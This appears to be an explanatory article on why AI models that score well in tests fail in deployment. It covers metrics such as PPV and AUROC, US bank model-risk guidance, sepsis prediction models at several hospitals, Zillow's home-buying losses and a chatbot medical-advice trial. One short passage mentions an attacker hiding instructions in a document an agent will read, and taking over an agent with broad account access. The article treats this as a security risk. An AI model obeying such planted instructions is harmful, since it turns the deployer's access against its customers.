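# Operational risk in AI deployment: why models that test well fail in use

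## What a test result shows and what operational risk is

Operational risk in AI deployment is the risk of loss that arises when an organisation puts an AI model to work. A hospital may use a model to identify patients who are becoming seriously ill, and a bank may use one to flag suspicious payments. People supply the model's input, software carries its output to other programs, and staff review some of that output. "Deployment" means a model in real use, together with its users, software connections, reviewers and workload. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use. It often did not build the model and may know little about how the developer tested it.

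Deployers usually choose a model because it did well in tests. But a test holds fixed many conditions that change in deployment, so a model can pass and still do harm in use.

### How a test produces a score

To test an AI model, an evaluator usually collects a fixed set of cases with known answers, runs the model on each, scores the outputs using a rule for what counts as correct, and averages the scores. "The model is 90% accurate" means that it got 90% of those cases right under that rule.

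The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that evaluators often don't make clear what a model's average score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The test questions are a sample from that population, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is too weak to rely on.

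An average score can also hide how a model fails. NIST looked at two sets of test questions on which a group of language models (AI systems that produce text) scored roughly 83% on average. One set was about simple tables of data, and the other was about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more likely to answer the same logic question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another, while their results on the table questions differed more from question to question. A deployer could send a recognisable kind of hard question to a person, but errors that come and go on the same question are harder to plan for.

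Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions that resemble those in the test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with automated driving. Engineers measure a car's safety on certain roads, in certain weather and traffic, and any claim about other conditions needs further evidence. The paper treats the users, environments and conditions as part of the claim itself.

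### Measures for a model that flags cases

Many deployed models give each case a score, and the deployer sets a threshold above which the score triggers an alert or action. For example, a hypothetical model screens 1,000 people for a disease that 50 of them have.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

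Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false alarms.

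The model is right about 895 of the 1,000 people in this table, so its overall accuracy is 89.5%. A model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate but would find no disease. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* contains the same warning about screening for rare conditions.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a model performs on people whose disease status is known, but nobody knows a patient's status when the alert arrives. PPV is the probability that a flagged patient has the disease, and for that reason Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider it more relevant in the clinic. PPV also depends heavily on prevalence. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the same model would flag 8 of them and 99 healthy people, so its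 PPV would fall to about 7%.

Developers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random case without the condition. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table above contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the model scores the true case higher in 42,750 of them. The table alone is not enough to calculate the AUROC because it records results at only one threshold.

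An AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of them and missed 20, and it also flagged 164 women with benign tumours. Its AUROC was 0.91. If every probability were divided by 100, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman could score above 1%, so the model would miss all 434 cancers at the 10% threshold.

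The choice of threshold is a judgement about harm. Here the model's output guides the choice between advanced and conservative surgery, and a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. "Net benefit" weighs the errors accordingly, by taking true positives as a share of all patients and subtracting one ninth of the share who are false positives. Van Calster and colleagues calculate a net benefit of 0.44 for the model, while advanced surgery for every woman would score about 0.43. The model therefore adds little at this threshold despite its high AUROC, though it may add more at a higher threshold. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that statistical scores alone are not enough to decide whether to use a model in practice.

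### Operational risk and model risk

Such scores do not measure operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, defines this in *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. An operational loss can occur even when the model is good, for example because a clerk loads the wrong data into it or a review team is too small for its workload.

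Model risk is a narrower idea. For fifteen years, the standard account in the United States was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2011), known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined model risk as the harm that may follow when a bank bases its decisions on model results that are "incorrect or misused". A model may contain fundamental errors, or a bank may use a sound model wrongly. The two agencies were especially concerned about use outside the environment for which developers designed a model. A bank may do this on purpose, by applying an existing model to a new product, or by accident, when its customers start to behave differently. The Federal Reserve's accompanying letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also counts misunderstanding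 a model's limitations and assumptions as a form of wrong use.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The agencies now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may result from decisions based on model output. The definition no longer mentions misuse, although the agencies kept the warning that a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it. Adding the word "financial" also made the definition narrower. The 2011 definition remains more useful outside banking, where the loss may fall on a patient or a customer. Under that definition, model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or from the misuse of a sound one.

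The new guidance is also less strict and narrower in scope. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions through software tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, says these models are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and announces a plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

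The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, addresses part of what the April text left out. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term, taken from an executive order, for roughly what US law calls artificial intelligence. It does not mean AI that surpasses people. The framework tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because its use adds to risks that banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk. It suggests that banks classify each use by its possible consequences, how much agency they give the system and how much human oversight it has. A simple agent with authority to start payments may then rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super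 Intelligence* (2026).

### A bad model, an attack and a bad deployment

When an AI system causes harm, people often say "the AI failed", which can mean any of three events that call for different remedies. The Basel Committee separates these events in its classification of bank losses. It lists "model errors" under product flaws, "hacking damage" under external fraud, and "model / system misoperation" under failures of execution and process. The Committee was not writing about AI in particular, but its categories apply well to AI.

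A bad model gives wrong answers even when people use it as its developers intended. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, describes an algorithm that US health systems used to decide which patients should receive extra help with their care. Its developers trained it to predict future healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm overlooked many who needed help. More careful hospital staff would not have changed its predictions.

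In an attack, someone tries to make the system fail. For example, an outsider might hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. The system can fail this way even if the model is good and the staff are competent, and the remedy is mostly security work.

A sound model can fail if it is deployed badly. Its alerts may reach a doctor too late to help, or appear so often that staff stop reading them. Abdelqader and colleagues believe that many more clinical tools fail because of bad implementation than because of weak models. They give no count, so this is an informed opinion from people who work with such tools.

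Real incidents often mix the three. A widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, combined a weak model with a poor deployment. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do far more damage if the deployer has given that agent access to every customer account. Whether the model or the deployment is at fault also depends on what the model was for. If a model reads adult chest scans well but fails when a clinic uses it on children, the developer will call that misuse, while the clinic may reply that nobody told it about the limit. Under the 2011 definition, both could be describing model risk, but they would disagree about who should have prevented it.

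### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula helps to show where a deployment can go wrong:

expected harm = number of cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per uncaught error

The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects before they do harm. The formula is a simplification, but it is useful because each cause of failure affects at least one of its terms.

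Consider an invented company that tries out a model on 1,000 cases a day and then adopts it for all of its business.

| | Pilot | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 3% |
| Errors a day | 10 | 3,000 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors a day | 2 | 2,100 |

Uncaught errors have risen from two a day in the pilot to 2,100. Volume has grown 100-fold, the error rate has tripled, and the share of errors that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5. Neither of the last two changes looks disastrous alone, but together the three multiply uncaught errors by 1,050 (100 × 3 × 3.5). If each uncaught error costs $50, the daily loss goes from $100 to $105,000. A manager who knew only the pilot would adjust for volume alone and prepare for 200 uncaught errors a day.

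The error rate rises when the model receives cases unlike those in its test, or when ordinary users describe their problems badly. The catch rate falls when reviewers trust the model too readily, when false alarms make them less attentive, or when they have more cases than they can properly check. Software permissions mostly affect the loss per uncaught error, because a wrong draft wastes a few minutes while a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Wider use raises the number of cases. Lin and colleagues point out that a system with more users can accumulate more failures without being less reliable, so more complaints don't prove that a model has got worse.

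These terms also affect one another. A company that takes on 100 times as many cases with the same reviewers will almost certainly lower its catch rate, which is partly why the manager's figure of 200 was wrong. Some losses involve no model error. If a correct alert arrives after the patient has deteriorated, the formula leaves out the loss unless the deployer counts the late alert as an error of the whole deployment.

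The formula's most serious limitation is that it gives an average. If the 2,100 uncaught errors arose independently, with each case having the same 2.1% chance of one, the daily total would fall between about 2,010 and 2,190 on 19 days out of 20. The company could hire staff and set money aside for that. But the same average over a 30-day month could also come from 29 days without an uncaught error and one day with 63,000, perhaps because a software update changed the format of the model's input overnight. Many failures at once from a single cause are known as a common-cause failure. The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess such risks in aggregate, looking for shared data, assumptions or methods that could affect several models at once. Under the OCC's November framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average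 performance.

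## When the cases differ from the test cases

An error rate measured in a pilot holds in full use only if the cases stay similar, and often they don't. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's test cases and the cases it is used on. The inputs may look different, the condition the model is meant to detect may be rarer or more common, or the same input may no longer predict the same outcome.

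### Inputs, prevalence and the link to the outcome

A different camera can alter a model's inputs. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes an algorithm that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In validation it found 87% of cases. In public clinics in northern India it found between 60% and 80%, and its specificity fell as low as 14%, so in the worst setting it flagged 86 of every 100 people without the disease. Mirugwe attributes part of the gap to the clinics' cameras, which photograph the eye without drops to widen the pupil and produce poorer images than those in the validation set.

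When a condition is rarer, a model's PPV can fall even if it ranks patients equally well. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. At its large academic hospitals, 3.9% of visits involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.88. At its critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, 0.9% of visits involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.25 at the academic hospitals and 0.12 at the critical access hospitals. The smaller hospitals had only 102 cases of sepsis, so the 0.12 is imprecise, but a fall is expected when a condition is rarer.

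The link between input and outcome is harder to check, because it often depends on how people work. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on records from US intensive care and then applied it, unchanged, to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American patients held back from training and 0.67 on the Berlin patients. The inputs included a marker for whether staff had measured each value at all. The existence of a blood test result is a warning sign if doctors order the test only when they are worried, but not if they order it for everyone. Do and colleagues acknowledge that such markers may encode local habits, though they don't measure how much of the drop this explains. The patients also differed. So did the definition of a case, because the Berlin data contained no laboratory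 cultures and the researchers instead inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

Each kind of shift needs its own response. A deployer who knows the new prevalence can calculate the new positive predictive value, and one with poor images can buy better cameras. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, nobody can tell from the inputs alone, so the deployer has to wait for outcomes and compare them with the model's scores.

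### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case involves the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm made by Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients. The model reads each inpatient's record every 15 to 20 minutes, produces a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff if the score crosses the hospital's threshold. The alerts are meant to prompt earlier treatment, because patients with sepsis are more likely to die if treatment is delayed.

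In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a validation of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026), a review of sepsis research, gives the sensitivity as 33% and the specificity as 83%. So in every 100 hospitalisations, the model flagged about 18, of which about two involved sepsis, and missed four or five other cases.

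Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic had defined a case. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but he saw little use for a hospital in a model built to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

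The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, which made the problem worse. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. Within 20 minutes the software reads the order and raises the patient's score. At 5 p.m. the patient's organs have deteriorated enough to meet the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who compares the score with the time of formal onset will record a correct prediction made more than two and a half hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and the alert added nothing. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the model through its inputs.

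In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the same model several times, each time discarding more of the predictions it had made late in a patient's illness.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
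| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. When predictions made after these orders were excluded, the model did no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the health data encodes clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

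The model's performance fell further when Kamran and colleagues cut off predictions at the first diagnostic order (AUROC 0.49) than at the first treatment order (0.55). Tests may therefore have given the model as much of a clue as drugs did, but doctors also tend to order tests first, which leaves the model with less time and less data. The researchers hypothesize that the model used antibiotics as an input. Epic owns the model, and they did not retrain it without that input.

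The study compared Epic's model with a simple one built from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Counting only predictions made before treatment began lowered the simple model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction is evidently hard for any model with so little information, which probably explains much of Epic's decline. The evidence for leakage is the further 0.06 by which Epic's score fell.

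*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) found much the same problem with timing in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. In 2,253 visits, the patient had sepsis and the model raised an alert. Half of these alerts came after onset, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. Within a six-hour window, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Clinicians could see the alerts throughout, so some may have prompted the orders that the study used to identify sepsis. If so, the true figures would probably be worse.

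### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made the local adjustment. To compare the sites fairly, it used the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

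| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV per hospital visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same four sites. The new version also depends much less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong and colleagues measured it against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues' result in Boston was less reassuring. Removing predictions made after the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although removing those made after orders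 for cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference under the same definition of sepsis.

A hospital still can't simply adopt another hospital's threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of its cases, and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. That threshold would have found fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at each of the other sites.

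Wong and colleagues suggest that the kind of sepsis matters, because patients who arrive at the emergency department with an infection are easier to identify than patients who develop one during a long and complicated stay. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, a referral centre for very ill patients.

A hospital with a slow laboratory could also get less from the model than one with a fast laboratory, even if their patients were identical. In the first hour of a visit, the model's scores are unreliable without the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. The study therefore left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no result. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42% (60% of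 the remaining 70%).

A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues graded the same scores on the same visits against three common definitions. Under the definition US hospitals use to report quality of care, 1.2% of visits involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.94. Under Sepsis-3, the research definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the figures were 2.9% and 0.89. Under the definition used for public health surveillance, they were 2.0% and 0.85.

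### Working out PPV from prevalence

In the four-site study, MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but its PPV was only 20%, while Oregon had an AUROC of 0.85 and a PPV of 26%. Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given sepsis into the probability of sepsis given an alert, explains why.

Take N patients, and write p for the prevalence. The model raises N × p × sensitivity correct alerts and N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) false ones. Dividing the correct alerts by the total gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

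PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

For Michigan, with a prevalence of 4.1%, a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, the rate of true alerts is 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.0246, and the rate of false alerts is 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.1630. The two rates sum to 0.1876, so PPV is 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876, or 13%, which matches the table.

The formula also reproduces the 2021 result for the first version. A prevalence of 6.6%, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% give a PPV of 12%. The denominator is the share of all patients whom the model flags, which here is 0.18.

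We can isolate the effect of prevalence by holding sensitivity at 0.60 and specificity at 0.94, as at Emory, while sepsis becomes rarer.

| Prevalence | Correct alerts per 10,000 patients | False alerts per 10,000 patients | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 210 | 579 | 27% |
| 2% | 120 | 588 | 17% |
| 1% | 60 | 594 | 9% |

The number of false alerts barely changes, because nearly everyone is free of sepsis in all three rows. Correct alerts fall in proportion to the disease. (Wong and colleagues report 25% for Emory, where the formula gives 27%. Rounding explains the difference, since a specificity of 0.935 would give 25%.)

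An alert carried much more information at MetroHealth, where patients with sepsis were 15 times as likely to be flagged as patients without it (0.60 ÷ 0.04), compared with five times in Oregon (0.60 ÷ 0.12). But sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon, which raised the PPV there. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, MetroHealth's model would have had a PPV of about 51% at Oregon's prevalence, and Oregon's model would have had a PPV of about 8% at MetroHealth's.

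In practice, sensitivity and specificity don't stay fixed when a model moves to a new hospital. A hospital with less sepsis usually has healthier patients, who may be easier to tell apart from those with sepsis. In the four-site study, specificity was highest where sepsis was rarest, which is consistent with this. The formula is therefore best for estimating the effect of a change in prevalence alone, and it can't replace checking the model on the hospital's own patients.

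### Scoring patients and scoring predictions

In the four-site table, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 2% to 4% of flagged predictions were followed by sepsis within four hours. Both sets of figures use the same scores and thresholds.

When researchers evaluate a model per patient, each hospital visit is one case, and the first alert counts as correct if sepsis follows at any time before discharge. When they evaluate it per prediction, each score the model produces, one every 15 minutes, is a case, and a flagged score counts as correct only if sepsis begins within the chosen period.

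A hypothetical patient develops sepsis 40 hours after admission. The model updates its risk score every 15 minutes, and the score crosses the alert threshold at hour 20 and stays above it. Evaluated per patient, this is one correct prediction. If each score is instead evaluated separately, and counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, only the last 16 of the 80 flagged scores are correct. The model's PPV for this patient is then 20%, although it gave the staff 20 hours' warning.

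Patients without sepsis lower the positive predictive value (PPV) much further, because each adds many scores, and any that are flagged are false alarms. At Michigan, the typical visit generated 93 predictions. Applying Bayes' rule to Michigan's results implies that sepsis followed within four hours of only about 0.2% of predictions, although it occurred in 4.1% of visits. At such a low prevalence, even a specificity of 0.96 leaves the PPV below 2%. Michigan's staff would have had to check 69 flagged scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours.

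Tuttle and colleagues ran both kinds of analysis on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. They used version 2 without local adjustment and in shadow mode, meaning it scored live patients without showing staff the results. Measured per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Measured per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

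They argue that scoring per patient makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, their analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alarm earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, compared with nearly seven days for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm for them. A nurse could not use this method at the bedside, because it requires knowing in advance which patients will develop sepsis and when.

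The size of the gap depends on the patients and on the details of the method. Do and colleagues compared similar methods on their Berlin data, which covered only intensive care patients. Using each patient's highest score gave about the same AUROC as using every hourly score, while a single prediction at a fixed time before onset gave a lower AUROC of 0.61. They prefer to count every score because hospitals monitor patients continuously. Tuttle and colleagues don't think either method is conclusive, and note that results per prediction depend on an arbitrary choice of time horizon.

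Which figure to use depends on what staff will do with an alert. If an alert puts a patient on a list for closer observation during the rest of the stay, the per-patient figure is relevant, and a PPV of 20% may be acceptable. If a doctor has to leave another patient and come at once, the four-hour figure is closer to the doctor's experience. If a hospital approved the model based on the per-patient figure but used it to call doctors urgently, staff would probably soon stop responding.

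### TREWS and lower mortality

Sepsis prediction may still be useful, even though one company's model performed poorly. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with help from nurses and intensive care doctors, and studied it at five hospitals. Clinicians could confirm its alerts in the system. Azamfirei and colleagues report that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between the patients. This was a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%). The two figures imply mortality of roughly 18% without prompt confirmation and 14% with it.

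That is a large difference for such a common cause of death, and Mirugwe cites the study as showing that TREWS reduced mortality. The study can't establish that, because it compared patients whose alerts staff confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts waited, without assigning them to the groups at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that an alert may wait because the team is small or overwhelmed, and patients do worse under such a team with or without an alert.

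A made-up example shows how much this could matter. A well-staffed ward and an overstretched ward each have 100 patients with sepsis. The first confirms 80 alerts promptly, and 12% of its patients die. The second confirms 20 promptly, and 20% of its patients die. Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect on mortality. Of the 100 patients with prompt confirmation, 13.6 will die on average (12% of 80 plus 20% of 20). Of the other 100, 18.4 will die (12% of 20 plus 20% of 80). Prompt confirmation would still appear to reduce mortality by 4.8 percentage points.

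The TREWS study adjusted for as many factors as it could, so its estimate is better than this crude comparison. But it could adjust only for what was in the records, and hospital records contain little about how busy a nurse was. The study could also understate the benefit if staff confirm alerts fastest for patients who are obviously very ill. TREWS probably helped some patients, but nobody knows how many. The result also applies to patients whose alerts got a quick response, so we can't assume it holds in a hospital where most alerts go unread.

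### When the deployment changes the cases

A deployment can also change its own cases. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. The patient may then meet the definition when they otherwise would not have, and the alert would be counted as correct partly because it prompted the orders.

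Wong and colleagues considered this possibility and found that recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the four health systems switched to version 2, which suggests that the switch did not distort the study's results much. But all four had already been using version 1 alerts, so the comparison can't show how having sepsis alerts at all had affected the records.

The effect can be stronger in a market, because the other party decides which of a model's outputs lead to a trade. Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from owners in 2018 under the name Zillow Offers. It estimated what a home would sell for, made the owner an offer, repaired the home and listed it for sale. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business.

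In a simplified example, a buyer whose estimates are right on average makes offers on 200 homes, each worth $400,000. Half the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Owners usually have some idea of what their home is worth, so all 100 who receive a high offer accept, but only 25 of the 100 who receive a low offer do.

| Offer | Offers made | Accepted | Overpayment per home | Total overpayment |
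|---|---|---|---|---|
| $420,000 | 100 | 100 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $380,000 | 100 | 25 | −$20,000 | −$500,000 |
| All | 200 | 125 | $12,000 | $1,500,000 |

The average error over all 200 homes is zero, so a test on every home in the city would find no bias. But the buyer overpays by an average of $12,000 on the 125 homes actually bought. This happens because the owners chose which offers to accept, not because the estimates got worse after the test. Economists call this adverse selection.

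The overpayment depends on how large the errors are and how well owners can spot them. If errors were $10,000 either way and owners behaved as before, the average overpayment would be $6,000. If owners accepted high and low offers equally often, it would be zero. A buyer can lower all its offers, but it will then lose some owners who would have taken a fair price. It also needs data on its own purchases to know how much to lower them. Data on all homes sold in the city won't help, because the buyer's errors didn't affect those sales.

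According to its company filings, Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the previous quarter, and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. That is about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 homes it held at the end of September. In its letter to shareholders, Zillow said it was closing its home-buying business because home prices had proved far more unpredictable than it had expected.

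That explanation describes a different problem from adverse selection. Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for several months later, after repairs. US home prices had been rising at a record pace, but the rise slowed in the second half of 2021. A forecast that assumes the summer's growth will continue is too high for every home in a city, including those whose owners would accept any offer. In the simplified example, if each home sold for $10,000 less than it had been worth on the day of purchase, the average loss would rise from $12,000 to $22,000. Adverse selection would cause $12,000 of that loss even if prices were flat.

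The speed of buying also affects losses. A company that buys three times as many homes with the same average error will lose three times as much in total, though no more on each home. Buying faster can also make each home more expensive to hold if renovations fall behind, because homes waiting for repairs cost money and remain exposed to changes in the market. In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, citing a renovation backlog and a shortage of capacity.

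These effects can reinforce one another. If forecasts for a whole city are too high, more owners accept, so the company buys fastest where it overestimates most. The $304 million may include all of these effects, and the total isn't enough to tell how much came from adverse selection. To find out, a company could compare the homes it bought with those whose owners turned down its offers and later sold to someone else. A weakening market would make its estimates too high for both groups, so if they were too high mainly for the homes it bought, the owners' choices would be the more likely cause.

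## When ordinary users supply the input

The sepsis models took their input from hospital records, but a chatbot that answers health questions relies on its users, who may not know what information the model needs. A test question normally contains every relevant fact and a single clear request. At home, users have to decide which symptoms to mention, describe them, understand the reply and act on it, and they can make a mistake at any of these steps.

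*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Wording a question for a chatbot takes effort. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of 15 users, participants described weighing each word before pressing enter, and one expected to end up in "a loop of rephrasing" whenever the chatbot misunderstood.

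### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much information is lost between a large language model (LLM) and its user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so a reader had to pick out what mattered.

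Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the 1,298 participants, all UK adults, to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they thought relevant. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list.

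When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, at 47%, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

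For GPT-4o, it is possible to see where the correct answers went.

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o receives the whole scenario | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mentions the condition while talking with a user | 65.7% |
| The user names it in the final answer | under 34.5% (upper limit for all three models) |

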